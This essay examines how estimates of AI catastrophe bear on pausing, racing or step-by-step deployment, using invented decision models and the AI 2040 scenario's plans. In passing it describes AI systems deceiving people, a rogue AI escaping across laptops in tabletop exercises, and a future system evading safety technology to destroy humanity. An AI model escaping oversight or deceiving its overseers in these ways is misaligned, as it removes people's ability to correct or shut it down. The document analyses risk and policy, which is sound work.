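# What a Probability of AI Catastrophe Implies for Pausing, Racing or Deploying Step by Step

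## What the probability refers to and what the policies are

A probability of AI catastrophe, often written p(doom), is a person's estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will kill everyone or permanently take control away from humans. People cite such estimates to argue for halting AI development, speeding it up or regulating it, and people with similar estimates often want opposite policies. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Hubinger still believed that Anthropic was "trying its best", but Jacob Coxon, the colleague he was agreeing with, had just resigned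 and accused the company of "gambling with our lives"; Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes both. Coxon wants the companies to coordinate, and perhaps to stop increasing capabilities for a time, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

According to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, the shorthand "p(doom)" began as a joke around the end of the 2000s among rationalists, an online community preoccupied with probability. L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* reports that The New York Times traced the first use to a Boston programmer in 2009. It credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, with making the term popular. The term reached the general public in 2023, after researchers signed an open letter on the danger.

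Prominent people have since given figures ranging from zero to 99.99%. The investor Marc Andreessen says zero. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks any figure is a wild guess and the event is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Scribner also gives about 20% for Elon Musk, 10% to 25% for Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 99.99% for the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, lists Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety at above 80% and Yudkowsky at above 95%, though she regards all such numbers as hunches.

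### Which event, by when, and given what conduct

A forecast needs a deadline and an event that an observer could recognise. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, takes this rule from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasters. Many statements of p(doom) lack one or the other. An estimate meant to guide policy also needs an assumption about what companies and governments do in the meantime, and people state that assumption even less often.

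Scribner reports that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) reserves the related term "x-risk" for extinction. Here, catastrophe means that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Loss of control is permanent when people can no longer correct or shut down the systems that run society and have no way to regain that ability. The definition of catastrophe excludes a collapse from which survivors rebuild.

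One person's figure can more than double when the event is defined more broadly. In April 2023, Paul Christiano, who later headed research at the US AI Safety Institute, published estimates of about 20% for an AI takeover and about 50% for the broader event that humanity has irreversibly spoiled its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Prakash Narayanan, who co-hosts a programme on AI, put doom by 2050 at "literally zero" in a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira. Yet Shapira notes in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* that Narayanan also gives a 5% chance that silicon substitutes will have replaced all human bodies by that year, which many people would count as extinction.

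The deadline matters as much. Tetlock takes part in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems do the forecasting. Harford reports its forecasts for AI killing about a billion people as under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. These figures are consistent, since the later date allows more time. How much Hubinger's 10% over ten years would grow with a later deadline depends on how the risk is spread over time. If the yearly risk stayed constant, it would compound to about 54% by 2100. If nearly all the danger came in a single period, such as the arrival of systems more capable than people in the early 2030s, the figure for 2100 would hardly exceed the figure for 2036. Journalists can easily get these details wrong. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" but changes it to "by 2030" a few lines later, and L'Express attributes his 10% to Coxon.

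Hubinger's post gave a number without saying what he assumed companies and governments would do. Coxon named a condition but gave no number when he told the BBC, as quoted in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, that unless development slows "there is a strong chance that we could all die".

Two terms keep these apart. The default risk is the probability of catastrophe if development goes on as it is now going. The conditional risk, written R(policy), is the probability of catastrophe if companies or governments adopt a named policy. An unqualified forecast is usually neither of these. It is an average of conditional risks, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each policy is:

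$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = \sum_i P(\text{policy}_i)\, R(\text{policy}_i)$$

Suppose a hypothetical forecaster sees a 30% chance of a treaty, under which the risk would be 2%, and a 70% chance that development carries on as now, at a risk of 15%. Her forecast is 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 15%, or 11.1%, while her default risk is 15%. Someone who hears only "11%" cannot work out either conditional risk, and the choice between the treaty and the status quo depends on both.

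Some people do say which case they mean. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, says that existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome "on the current path of development", a phrase from the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Yudkowsky states his condition in a book title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked experts about harm between 2025 and 2030 under the current business path. Scribner charts the answers as 21.5% for catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8% for catastrophic harm from false information. Catastrophic harm in that survey is evidently much milder than extinction.

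Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has given similar probabilities for several of these events. In 2025 he put the chance that AI systems "take over" at 10% to 20%, with no date, and called it a "wild guess", as Fortune reported. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate" for AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. A month later he gave the Guardian a figure of 10% to 20% for extinction over the next few decades, in an interview covered by *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) reports that his time frame has shortened from 30–50 years to perhaps ten or less. These forecasts are hard to reconcile, because an AI takeover need not kill everyone and extinction within several decades includes extinction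 within ten years, so one would expect the broader events to get visibly higher numbers.

Hinton told the Guardian that he was not predicting anything and wanted only to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. In June 2024 he had told METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that his independent impression was above 50%, and that his figure was 10% to 20% once he took other people's opinions into account. A probability can therefore change by a factor of three or more depending on whose judgement it expresses. He also told the Guardian that nobody would get into a car that had a 10% chance of overturning. That is sound advice for someone who can stay at home, but whether humanity has a similar option, and at what risk, is a question about R(policy).

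### The policies

Most of the proposals concern the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time and the work of building the next ones. In a unilateral pause, one company or country stops frontier development while others continue. Hardly anyone campaigns for this by name. The closest to an advocate is David Sacks, co-chair of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose position comes from hostility to regulation. According to Business Today, he argues that companies with dangerous unreleased models should slow themselves down rather than ask the government to step in.

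In a coordinated pause, all the leading developers stop or slow together under an agreement that outsiders can check. Jacob Tsimerman announced just after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026 that he would leave mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers reports that Tsimerman thinks an international treaty to slow development would probably do far more good than the mathematics he now hopes to contribute. Campaigners have called a March for an AI Treaty for 14 November 2026. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei asks for a slowdown that includes rival companies and eventually other countries.

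A conditional pause is a commitment, made in advance, to stop if a stated danger sign appears. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, the office of US senator Bernie Sanders points to statements in which major AI companies indicate that they would halt or pause if their technology became difficult to operate safely or outran their safeguards, but complains that none has taken meaningful steps to back this up. "Difficult to operate safely" is a loose trigger, and the company itself would have to decide whether it had been met, with a product half built. Coxon's temporary limit is a conditional pause as well as a form of coordination, since he would apply it if safety measures fail to keep pace.

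An indefinite halt has no end date. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one in September 2026, and *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* sets out its terms. It would ban developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, defined as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face dissolution. The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to stop such systems from appearing elsewhere. How soon the ban would apply depends on where the threshold for superintelligence falls. Narayanan thinks AI may already be smarter than any individual human, and on that view the ban would apply almost immediately.

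Strict regulation imposes binding duties, such as licensing, audits and proof of safety before training or release, without a general stop. The closest recent example is in the same bill from Sanders and Casar. According to the Los Angeles Times, it would pause advanced development until a new federal department had written its rules, then require federal approval before developers deploy advanced systems. A supporter could therefore want the approval regime and oppose the permanent ban, or the reverse. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

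Racing means developing as fast as possible to get there before a rival. President Trump advocates it most plainly. He said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins", and he wants the United States to keep its lead over China. Business Today reports that he also called fears about AI a hoax, so he doesn't have to reconcile racing with a high estimate of the danger. Coxon describes a different reason for racing at Anthropic. He says people there understand the stakes and press on because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. The company might well dispute that description, but the reasoning is coherent, and it starts from a high estimate of the danger, which Trump rejects.

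Iterative deployment means releasing successive systems in small steps and correcting faults as they appear. It relies on continuity, the belief that capabilities and dangers grow gradually enough for small failures to come before catastrophic ones. Zack Korman, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, argued for that premise in a 2026 debate. According to Shapira's summary in *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, Korman expects security failures to give people plenty of chances to learn, fight back and, if necessary, stop the development of risky systems. "Bad things can happen without it being extinction," Korman said. Because he allows for a later stop, his position overlaps with a conditional pause, though nobody has yet specified what would trigger it.

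In public argument, people use the word "slowdown" for several of these policies. Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both endorsed Amodei's call in September 2026, which a listener could have taken to mean a treaty with China, a pact among American companies, a licensing law, or each company easing off by itself. Ed Zitron, a critic of the industry, complained that "nobody has given a substantive explanation of what 'slowdown' means", and the MyJoyOnline article that quotes him raises the question of who would police one. Anthropic's unilateral commitment was to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems. That may make a later pause easier to verify, but it doesn't require Anthropic to slow down.

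## Why one probability is compatible with opposite policies

"The risk is high, therefore we should pause" sounds like a single step, but it has four premises:

1. If development goes on as it is now going, the risk of catastrophe is high.
2. A pause would lower that risk.
3. The reduction is worth what the pause costs.
4. The pause that companies or governments can bring about is the one the other premises describe.

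A figure such as Hubinger's 10% supports the first premise at most. Someone can accept the 10% and reject any of the others.

### What each argument needs besides the number

Amodei's change of mind about slowing down shows how much support for a pause can depend on whether it would lower the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he writes that a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he thinks researchers would have learned little from the extra time. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how alignment goes wrong, and he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His estimate of the danger may have risen as well, since he also cites faster progress and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. But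 his objection to the 2023 pause would have applied at any level of risk. That objection is also weaker than he makes it sound, because he counts time for public deliberation as a benefit of slowing down now, and the public could have used that time in 2023 too.

How much harm a pause would do depends mostly on what one expects from AI. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a pause that delays medical research by three years would lead to a great many preventable deaths. Someone who doubts that AI will cure much, or who thinks mainly of future generations, will see little harm in the same pause.

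The case for a pause also depends on which pause is on offer. In September 2026 President Trump rejected a slowdown and Beijing called the idea a "Cold War playbook", according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting model training. In a comment quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine. In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures suggests starting with American regulation and extending it to other countries later, partly because it thinks this would slow China too. These measures could each affect the risk differently, so someone persuaded by imagining a worldwide halt still needs a reason to support a limit on the pace of American development.

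People who want responsible developers to build powerful AI first also start from a high default risk. They argue that if these developers stop, somebody else will build it less safely or use it worse. They also have to assume that adding another serious competitor doesn't speed up the race enough to cancel the advantage. Amodei makes a version of this argument when he writes that not building AI may simply place it in the hands of authoritarian powers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and says that the size of the risk depends on what builders and governments do. The argument for building first requires this, because if the risk were fixed, it would be the same whoever built AI. How much difference careful builders make is still disputed. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's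 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out great if everyone does their job.

The same estimates of risk can support opposite policies, depending on how you expect a rival to behave. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes two countries racing to build superintelligence. You think there is a 50% chance of extinction if you build it first and a 60% chance if your competitor does. If your competitor is going to rush, you have good reason to rush too, since you would lower the risk and get a better world if everyone survives. But if the risk would be only 10% with neither country rushing, then rushing when your competitor holds back adds 40 points of risk, and winning may well not be worth that. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, compares this to a stag hunt, a game in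 which each player does best by cooperating if the other does.

A low risk justifies carrying on as before only if no precaution is worth its burdens at that level of risk. Carlsmith points out that regulators demand detailed safety cases for nuclear power and commercial flight, and he thinks a private company that might kill everyone should have to provide at least as much. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely can still accept this argument, provided they think such a requirement would work.

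A low forecast may also depend on precautions that the forecaster expects, since it averages over the policies she thinks possible. If she is 90% sure of strict regulation, and puts the risk at 1% with it and 21% without it, her forecast is 3%. A minister who drops the regulation because the forecast is only 3% would, by her estimate, raise the risk to 21%.

A risk can also be low for each decision and high for all of them together. If each of a hundred releases carried an independent 0.2% chance of catastrophe, the total would be about 18%. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses this kind of case against people who hope that the precautionary principle will settle the matter. Roughly, the principle is to avoid policies that are sufficiently likely to cause very serious harm. It is likely to favour one more release, because the added risk is tiny and the benefits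 are large, but it would probably favour caution about the whole series. Vredenburgh sees nothing in the principle that determines whether an official should assess the releases one at a time or together.

### Three people who agree on 20%

A simple model makes the missing premises explicit. Let the best outcome have the value 1: powerful AI arrives without delay, there is no catastrophe, and no rival is ahead. Let catastrophe have the value 0. A policy then scores

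$$\text{value} = (1 - R)(1 - L \cdot v) - D \cdot d$$

R is the conditional risk under the policy, v is the chance that a rival ends up ahead if there is no catastrophe, and L is the share of value lost if a rival does. D is the value lost per year of delay, and d is the number of years. With probability R, everything is lost. Otherwise the outcome is worth 1 if no rival is ahead and 1 − L if one is, which averages to 1 − L·v. The last term subtracts the value lost to delay.

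Anna, Ben and Clara are three hypothetical people who all think that developers are now racing and that the risk of catastrophe if this continues is 20%. They agree that a rival would then have a 20% chance of ending up ahead (v = 0.2), that this would destroy 30% of the value of the future (L = 0.3), and that each year of delay loses 1% (D = 0.01). So racing scores 0.8 × 0.94, or 0.752, for each of them.

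Anna believes a treaty is within reach. It would stop all the leading developers for three years, cut the risk to 8% and leave the rival's chances unchanged. The pause scores 0.92 × 0.94 − 0.03, or 0.835, so she wants the treaty.

Ben thinks the most he can get is a three-year pause in which only his own country stops. He expects this to raise the risk slightly, to 22%, because developers he trusts less would build the first dangerous systems, and to raise the rival's chance of ending up ahead to 70%. His pause scores 0.78 × 0.79 − 0.03, or 0.586, so he prefers to race.

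Clara expects engineers to learn from small failures what to fix before a large one happens. She thinks releasing systems step by step would cause a half-year delay and cut the risk to 10%. That policy scores 0.9 × 0.94 − 0.005 = 0.841. She thinks a three-year coordinated pause would cut the risk only to 17%, because people learn less about systems that nobody is using. The pause scores 0.750, slightly below racing.

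Suppose that Anna and Ben do not share Clara's belief that small failures help reduce the risk, and expect the risk to stay at 20% under step-by-step release.

| | Racing | Three-year pause | Step-by-step release | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.752 | 0.835 | 0.747 | Coordinated pause |
| Ben | 0.752 | 0.586 | 0.747 | Racing |
| Clara | 0.752 | 0.750 | 0.841 | Iterative deployment |

Anna and Ben disagree about diplomacy and needn't disagree about AI, so a better estimate of the default risk wouldn't help them resolve their dispute. If Ben came to think that Anna's treaty was available, he would also score it at 0.835 and change sides. Clara and Anna disagree about how engineers learn to make systems safe. Evidence on that would probably also shift their estimates of the default risk, though not necessarily by the same amount.

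A pause that leaves the rival's chances unchanged beats racing here if it lowers the risk by more than D·d/(1 − L·v), which for a three-year pause is 0.03/0.94, or about 3.2 percentage points. Clara's pause lowers it by 3 points, which is slightly too little. Ben's pause would have to lower the risk much further because it improves the rival's chances. Even if it cut the risk to 8%, as Anna's does, it would score only 0.697, and it would have to cut the risk to about 1% to match racing. If Ben did not care who ended up ahead (L = 0), a unilateral pause with a risk of 8% would score 0.89, compared with 0.80 for racing.

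Carlsmith's two countries fit the same formula if one ignores the cost of delay and assumes that, when neither rushes, each is equally likely to end up ahead. If the competitor holds back, rushing scores 0.5 and holding back scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.5L). Holding back is better unless L exceeds about 0.89, meaning that a world led by the competitor would be almost as bad as extinction. If the competitor rushes, rushing is better whatever the value of L, given the 60% risk if the competitor goes first.

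The inputs for Anna, Ben and Clara are invented, and real estimates of R for each policy are hard to find. The model also leaves out disasters short of catastrophe and treats a rival's behaviour as fixed, although one country's restraint might influence another's. These omissions matter a lot for choosing a policy, but less for whether one probability can support different choices, because a richer model would only add inputs on which Anna, Ben and Clara could disagree.

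### Where the number does constrain the choice

A policy can't remove more risk than there is. If the default risk is 20%, a policy that removed all of it would raise the score from 0.752 to 0.94, a gain of 0.188. If each year of delay lowers the score by 0.01, someone who wants a pause only to avoid catastrophe shouldn't accept one longer than about 19 years, even if it removed all the risk. At a default risk of 1%, the largest possible gain is 0.0094, which justifies a pause of at most a little over eleven months. So a permanent ban of the kind that Sanders and Casar propose is hard to defend at 20% unless one thinks that delay lowers the score by much less than 0.01 a year.

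The cap applies only to the part of a policy's value that comes from preventing catastrophe. A government might accept greater losses for a measure that also keeps a rival from getting ahead, and in that case the default risk doesn't limit how much it should give up.

When catastrophe is almost certain, a policy can do little additional harm by raising the risk. At a default risk of 99%, racing scores 0.0094, so making the risk worse can lower the score by at most that much. The delay term is misleading here, because the formula subtracts 0.03 for a three-year pause even if a catastrophe follows anyway. In reality, delaying a near-certain extinction by three years gives everybody three more years of life. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point in a footnote to *AI Survival Stories*, where they say that if humanity is going to fail in any case, it should want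 to fail later.

One argument in online discussions of AI risk is that a 1% and a 99% probability of catastrophe lead to opposite policies. Its proponent assumes that people have limited concern for the distant future and that AI's possible benefits are about as large as its possible harms. He concludes that at 1%, governments should regulate against unlikely disasters, but a broad pause would do more harm than good. At 99%, he thinks they should stop AI even if billions of people die as a result.

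The two limits support about half of this. At 1%, the cap rules out a long pause if each year of delay loses 0.01. But if the loss is a hundredth of that, because one gives great weight to future generations, a perfect pause would be worthwhile for up to 94 years. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on his assumption about the distant future. Even with that assumption, a probability of 1% rules out only measures that cause large losses, and leaves open the choice between licensing, staged release and doing nothing. At 99%, the losses from a halt hardly matter, but the halt must still lower the risk. Someone who is 99% sure of catastrophe and thinks people would evade any ban has no reason to expect a ban to save anyone, though it may gain time.

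Most of the public figures lie well inside these extremes. Amodei's 10% to 25% would justify a perfect pause of up to 9 to 24 years at a loss of 0.01 a year, and he is asking for one or two. The limit on the pause's length would rule out two years only if the default risk were below about 2%. In the range most often debated, the size of the risk seldom excludes a policy that anyone is seriously proposing, and what matters is how much of the risk the policy removes.

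### Why the reasons for expecting survival matter

Two people can also agree on the odds and disagree about why humanity would survive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sort the possibilities into four "survival stories":

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
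- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

They look thousands of years ahead and count both near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as failures to survive. They don't count a future in which AI holds political control but leaves people considerable freedom in their private lives, even though humans would have permanently lost control.

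Their method treats the stories as successive layers of protection, each with some chance of working if the ones before it have failed. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the risk is the product of the four chances of failure. If each layer has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, the risk is about 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is one in ten thousand. Commenting on the paper in *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that, because of how the layers are related, someone with no view about them should arrive at a higher figure than one might first think. In their responses to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept a correction in the opposite direction from the philosopher Leonard Dung, who pointed out that they may have missed some ways of surviving, such as aligned AI systems holding misaligned ones in check. Their method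 therefore gives an upper bound, though they doubt that it overstates the risk by much.

One of their illustrative characters is an "alignment fan", who gives technical plateau a 10% chance, cultural plateau 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%. The risk is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%. We can also imagine a "ban fan" who swaps the middle two figures, giving cultural plateau 50% and alignment 20%. The risk is still 21.6%, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

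Yet the two should spend their effort differently. For the alignment fan, raising alignment's chance from 50% to 60% lowers the risk by 4.3 points, while raising the chance of a ban from 20% to 30% lowers it by only 2.7. The reverse is true for the ban fan. This advice assumes that ten points are equally hard to gain for alignment and for a ban, which may well be false. Cappelen and colleagues say that the best strategy depends both on how likely each story is and on how much people can change its chances.

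They also describe the policies that follow from each story. If scientific barriers will stop AI, preventing extinction requires very little, and safety researchers can concentrate on lesser harms such as misinformation. If alignment is the best hope, they recommend technical research into AI systems' goals, and also treating those systems well and perhaps giving them rights, so that the systems have less reason to fight people. People who expect oversight to work have reason to invest in tools for detecting and shutting down misaligned systems.

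Their most surprising advice is for people who put their hopes in a ban. They think accidents are one of the most likely ways for a ban to come about, and describe a scenario in which safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody halts development, and by 2040 a more powerful system evades the technology and destroys humanity. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing one may hardly affect the chance of a ban, but they want safety advocates to be ready to turn an accident into a ban. They also suggest that people who hope for a ban may have reason to prefer liability after an accident over licensing beforehand, because liability prevents fewer accidents. People who hope for alignment or oversight don't have this reason to want weaker licensing.

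Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who goes easy on safety in the hope of a useful accident is treating the accident's victims as mere means. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they support exploiting accidents that happen, but not causing or allowing them. This answers the objection for campaigning after an accident, but it is less convincing as a defence of choosing liability over licensing on the grounds that more accidents would get through.

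In another footnote, Cappelen and colleagues concede that the risk conditional on a safety strategy may be a better guide to choosing a strategy than the unconditional percentages they calculate.

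## The probability of catastrophe under each policy

Anna, Ben and Clara each estimated the risk of every policy they could choose. Real forecasters usually publish a single number, which mixes how dangerous they think the technology is with what they expect people to do about it.

Two forecasters can both put the probability of AI catastrophe at 20% and disagree about how much a treaty would reduce it. Suppose Dora puts the risk at 65% if companies keep racing and 5% under a treaty, and is 75% confident that governments will sign one. Emil puts the risk at 21% with racing and 11% with a treaty, and gives the treaty a 10% chance. Dora thinks a treaty would remove 60 percentage points of risk, while Emil thinks it would remove 10. If the negotiations collapsed, Dora's overall forecast would rise to 65% and Emil's to 21%, although neither would have learned anything about AI.

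A forecaster's probability of AI catastrophe may depend partly on what the forecaster expects the person hearing it to do. If the head of an AI company hears "20%" from a forecaster who assumed that his company would race, he can't use that figure to decide whether to race.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says that researchers would probably solve alignment if governments slowed development and did it really well. However, he expects that researchers won't solve it in time. Much of his pessimism is therefore about governments and companies, and someone who knew only his overall forecast would miss that.

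### Two meanings of "the risk if there is a pause"

Even when a forecaster gives a figure for each policy, "the risk if there is a pause" may mean either the risk in futures where a pause happens or the risk if somebody brought about a pause in the world as it is. Writers on causation denote the first by P(catastrophe | pause) and the second by P(catastrophe | do(pause)). A government choosing a policy needs the second, which R(pause) stands for.

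The two differ because pauses don't happen at random. Governments that agree to one are probably more careful about AI in other ways, and those precautions would lower the risk even without a pause. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, half with careful governments and half with careless ones. Careful governments pause in 40 of their 50 futures, and careless ones in 10 of theirs. In every future, a pause lowers the risk by 4 percentage points.

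| | Futures with a pause | Risk with a pause | Futures without a pause | Risk without a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful governments | 40 | 4% | 10 | 8% |
| Careless governments | 10 | 24% | 40 | 28% |
| All | 50 | 8% | 50 | 24% |

Pausing removes 4 points of risk, but someone who compares the futures with a pause to those without one will think it removes 16. The other 12 points come from careful governments, which are in most of the futures with a pause and few of those without one. With the value formula and the costs that Anna, Ben and Clara agreed on, a reduction of 16 points would justify a pause of about 15 years, and a reduction of 4 points would justify less than four years.

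The error can also run the other way. Kokotajlo's team has run about a hundred tabletop exercises in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. In roughly four of them, countries shut down most of the world's AI data centres because a rogue AI had escaped and was moving from one collection of laptops to another. Comparing those games with quieter ones could make shutdowns look dangerous, even though countries ordered them in response to the rogue AI.

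A forecaster can avoid both errors by keeping today's governments and companies as they are and imagining that one close vote had gone the other way. Governments that agreed to a pause narrowly and reluctantly would probably enforce it poorly, so it might lower the probability of catastrophe by less than 4 points in the careless futures.

### Whether the odds belong to AI or to a way of building it

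A blogger argued in July 2026 that the risk of building AI in the present way should be compared with the risk of a different way that might bring the same benefits more safely. People often weigh the risk against the benefits instead, so someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction and a 30% chance of utopia may conclude that AI is a good bet. The blogger likened this to driving to a new job at 200 miles an hour because there is only a 10% chance of dying on the way and a 30% chance that the job will transform your life. The driver should compare that speed with a normal one. People who expect wonderful things from AI should be especially unwilling to take a careless route, since they have the most to lose.

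This is a good objection to anyone who argues that we should carry on as now because the upside is bigger than the downside. It doesn't show that a safer route exists. The blogger accepts that restricting AI projects could conceivably lead to some other irreversible ruin, but doubts that people usually have this in mind when they weigh utopia against extinction.

Several commenters agreed that one should compare policies but disputed how good the alternatives are. One expected a pause to make it more likely that a less responsible organisation would build superintelligence. He thought that unusually thoughtful policies might halve the risk, which would still leave it recklessly high. But halving a 20% risk removes 10 percentage points, which would justify several years of delay given the harm from delay assumed above. His reply therefore gives more reason to doubt that humanity will be safe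 than to oppose slowing down.

Another commenter rejected the car comparison, saying that humanity has already jumped out of an aeroplane without a parachute and that campaigners for a pause are proposing to get back on board. On this view, nobody can now prevent superintelligence, so people should improvise whatever might reduce the harm. This is a claim about politics, and it would be wrong if a treaty to prevent superintelligence held.

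A third reply implies that people who are pessimistic about everything else should be the most willing to gamble on fast AI, because they expect war or a reckless rival to ruin humanity anyway. People who think researchers will steadily get better at alignment should want to wait.

Two other replies raise trade-offs that the comparison with normal driving leaves out. A careful driver still arrives the same morning, but if the safe route takes 40 years, most of the people now in power will die before it ends. One commenter thinks they care mainly about themselves and their families, so they face a choice between risk and delay. The car also reaches the same job at either speed, whereas building AI cautiously might make the best outcomes less likely along with the worst. If so, comparing policies requires the chance of a very good future under each one as well as the chance of catastrophe.

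### The estimates in *AI 2040*

The fullest published set of such estimates accompanies *AI 2040*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, released in July 2026. The scenario recommends its "Plan A" but does not predict it. In Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. This is a coordinated pause in the terms used here. Developers stop in 2029 and again from 2035, and continue more slowly in between.

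Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, goes through the plan year by year. In 2029 the two countries declare their AI chips, admit each other's inspectors and halt all new training, while companies continue to run existing models. By the end of that year each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its computing power. Research resumes in 2030 under four principles:

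- Buy time: regulators slow progress whenever they need to in order to be confident of safety.
- Total research transparency: developers publish almost everything about how they train frontier models, though customers' use stays private.
- Broad diffusion: dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.
- Reversibility: if the deal breaks down, each side can destroy the computing power that the other has built since signing.

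To make the last principle credible, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival can seize or wreck them without attacking the owner's territory. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, developers stop making it more capable. Researchers then use enormous numbers of these systems to work on alignment. Developers keep them in guarded data centres, where AI systems from other companies monitor them for misbehaviour. Around 2040, if the science is good enough, people hand some authority over to AI and development towards superintelligence resumes.

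The authors chose roughly a decade because they don't expect the agreement to last much longer. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, points out in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the last major nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026 and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The team also calculates that a country hiding 1.5% of the world's chips could use them to gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than ten years.

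The other plans describe what the United States might do instead. Under Plan B, it sabotages Chinese AI to gain time for safety work. Under Plan C, the leading American company uses part of its lead for safety work, and a variant called C+ adds domestic regulation. Plan D is a race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources going to safety. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, estimated the results of each plan if governments or companies attempt it from early 2029, and five authors gave odds that each plan will happen. Hamamoto reports both sets of figures. The table gives Lifland's estimate of the chance of a misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own seize control. This is close to catastrophe as defined here, but narrower.

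| Plan | Chance of misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leader spends some of its lead | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |

These figures show how little one can learn about a policy from an overall forecast. If one takes the middle of each range as the odds of adoption and ignores every other possibility, the overall chance of takeover is about 61%. If campaigners made Plan A ten points more likely at the expense of all the others, that chance would fall only to about 57%, even though Lifland estimates that the risk is 47 points lower under Plan A than under racing. These totals are rough because they combine one author's risk estimates with five authors' odds of adoption.

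The table also estimates the chance of a great future, which a comparison of risks would leave out. Lifland puts it at only 42% under Plan A, compared with a 72% chance of avoiding takeover. Much of the difference presumably consists of futures in which people keep control of AI and a few of them use it to dominate everyone else. The authors worry a good deal about an AI-enabled dictatorship, and one of their tabletop games ended with the American and Chinese leaders dividing the world between them after researchers had solved alignment.

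Kokotajlo gives a lower risk for Plan A than the one in the table. 80,000 Hours reports that he puts the chance of "total catastrophe" under it at about 15% and compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone. According to Hamamoto, the individual authors' estimates of takeover under Plan A run from 19% to 30%. Kokotajlo may have been describing a worse event than takeover, or a better-run version of the plan. 80,000 Hours gives a 5–20% chance that Plan A "or something like it" is adopted, which is higher than the 3–15% for the plan itself because it includes similar plans.

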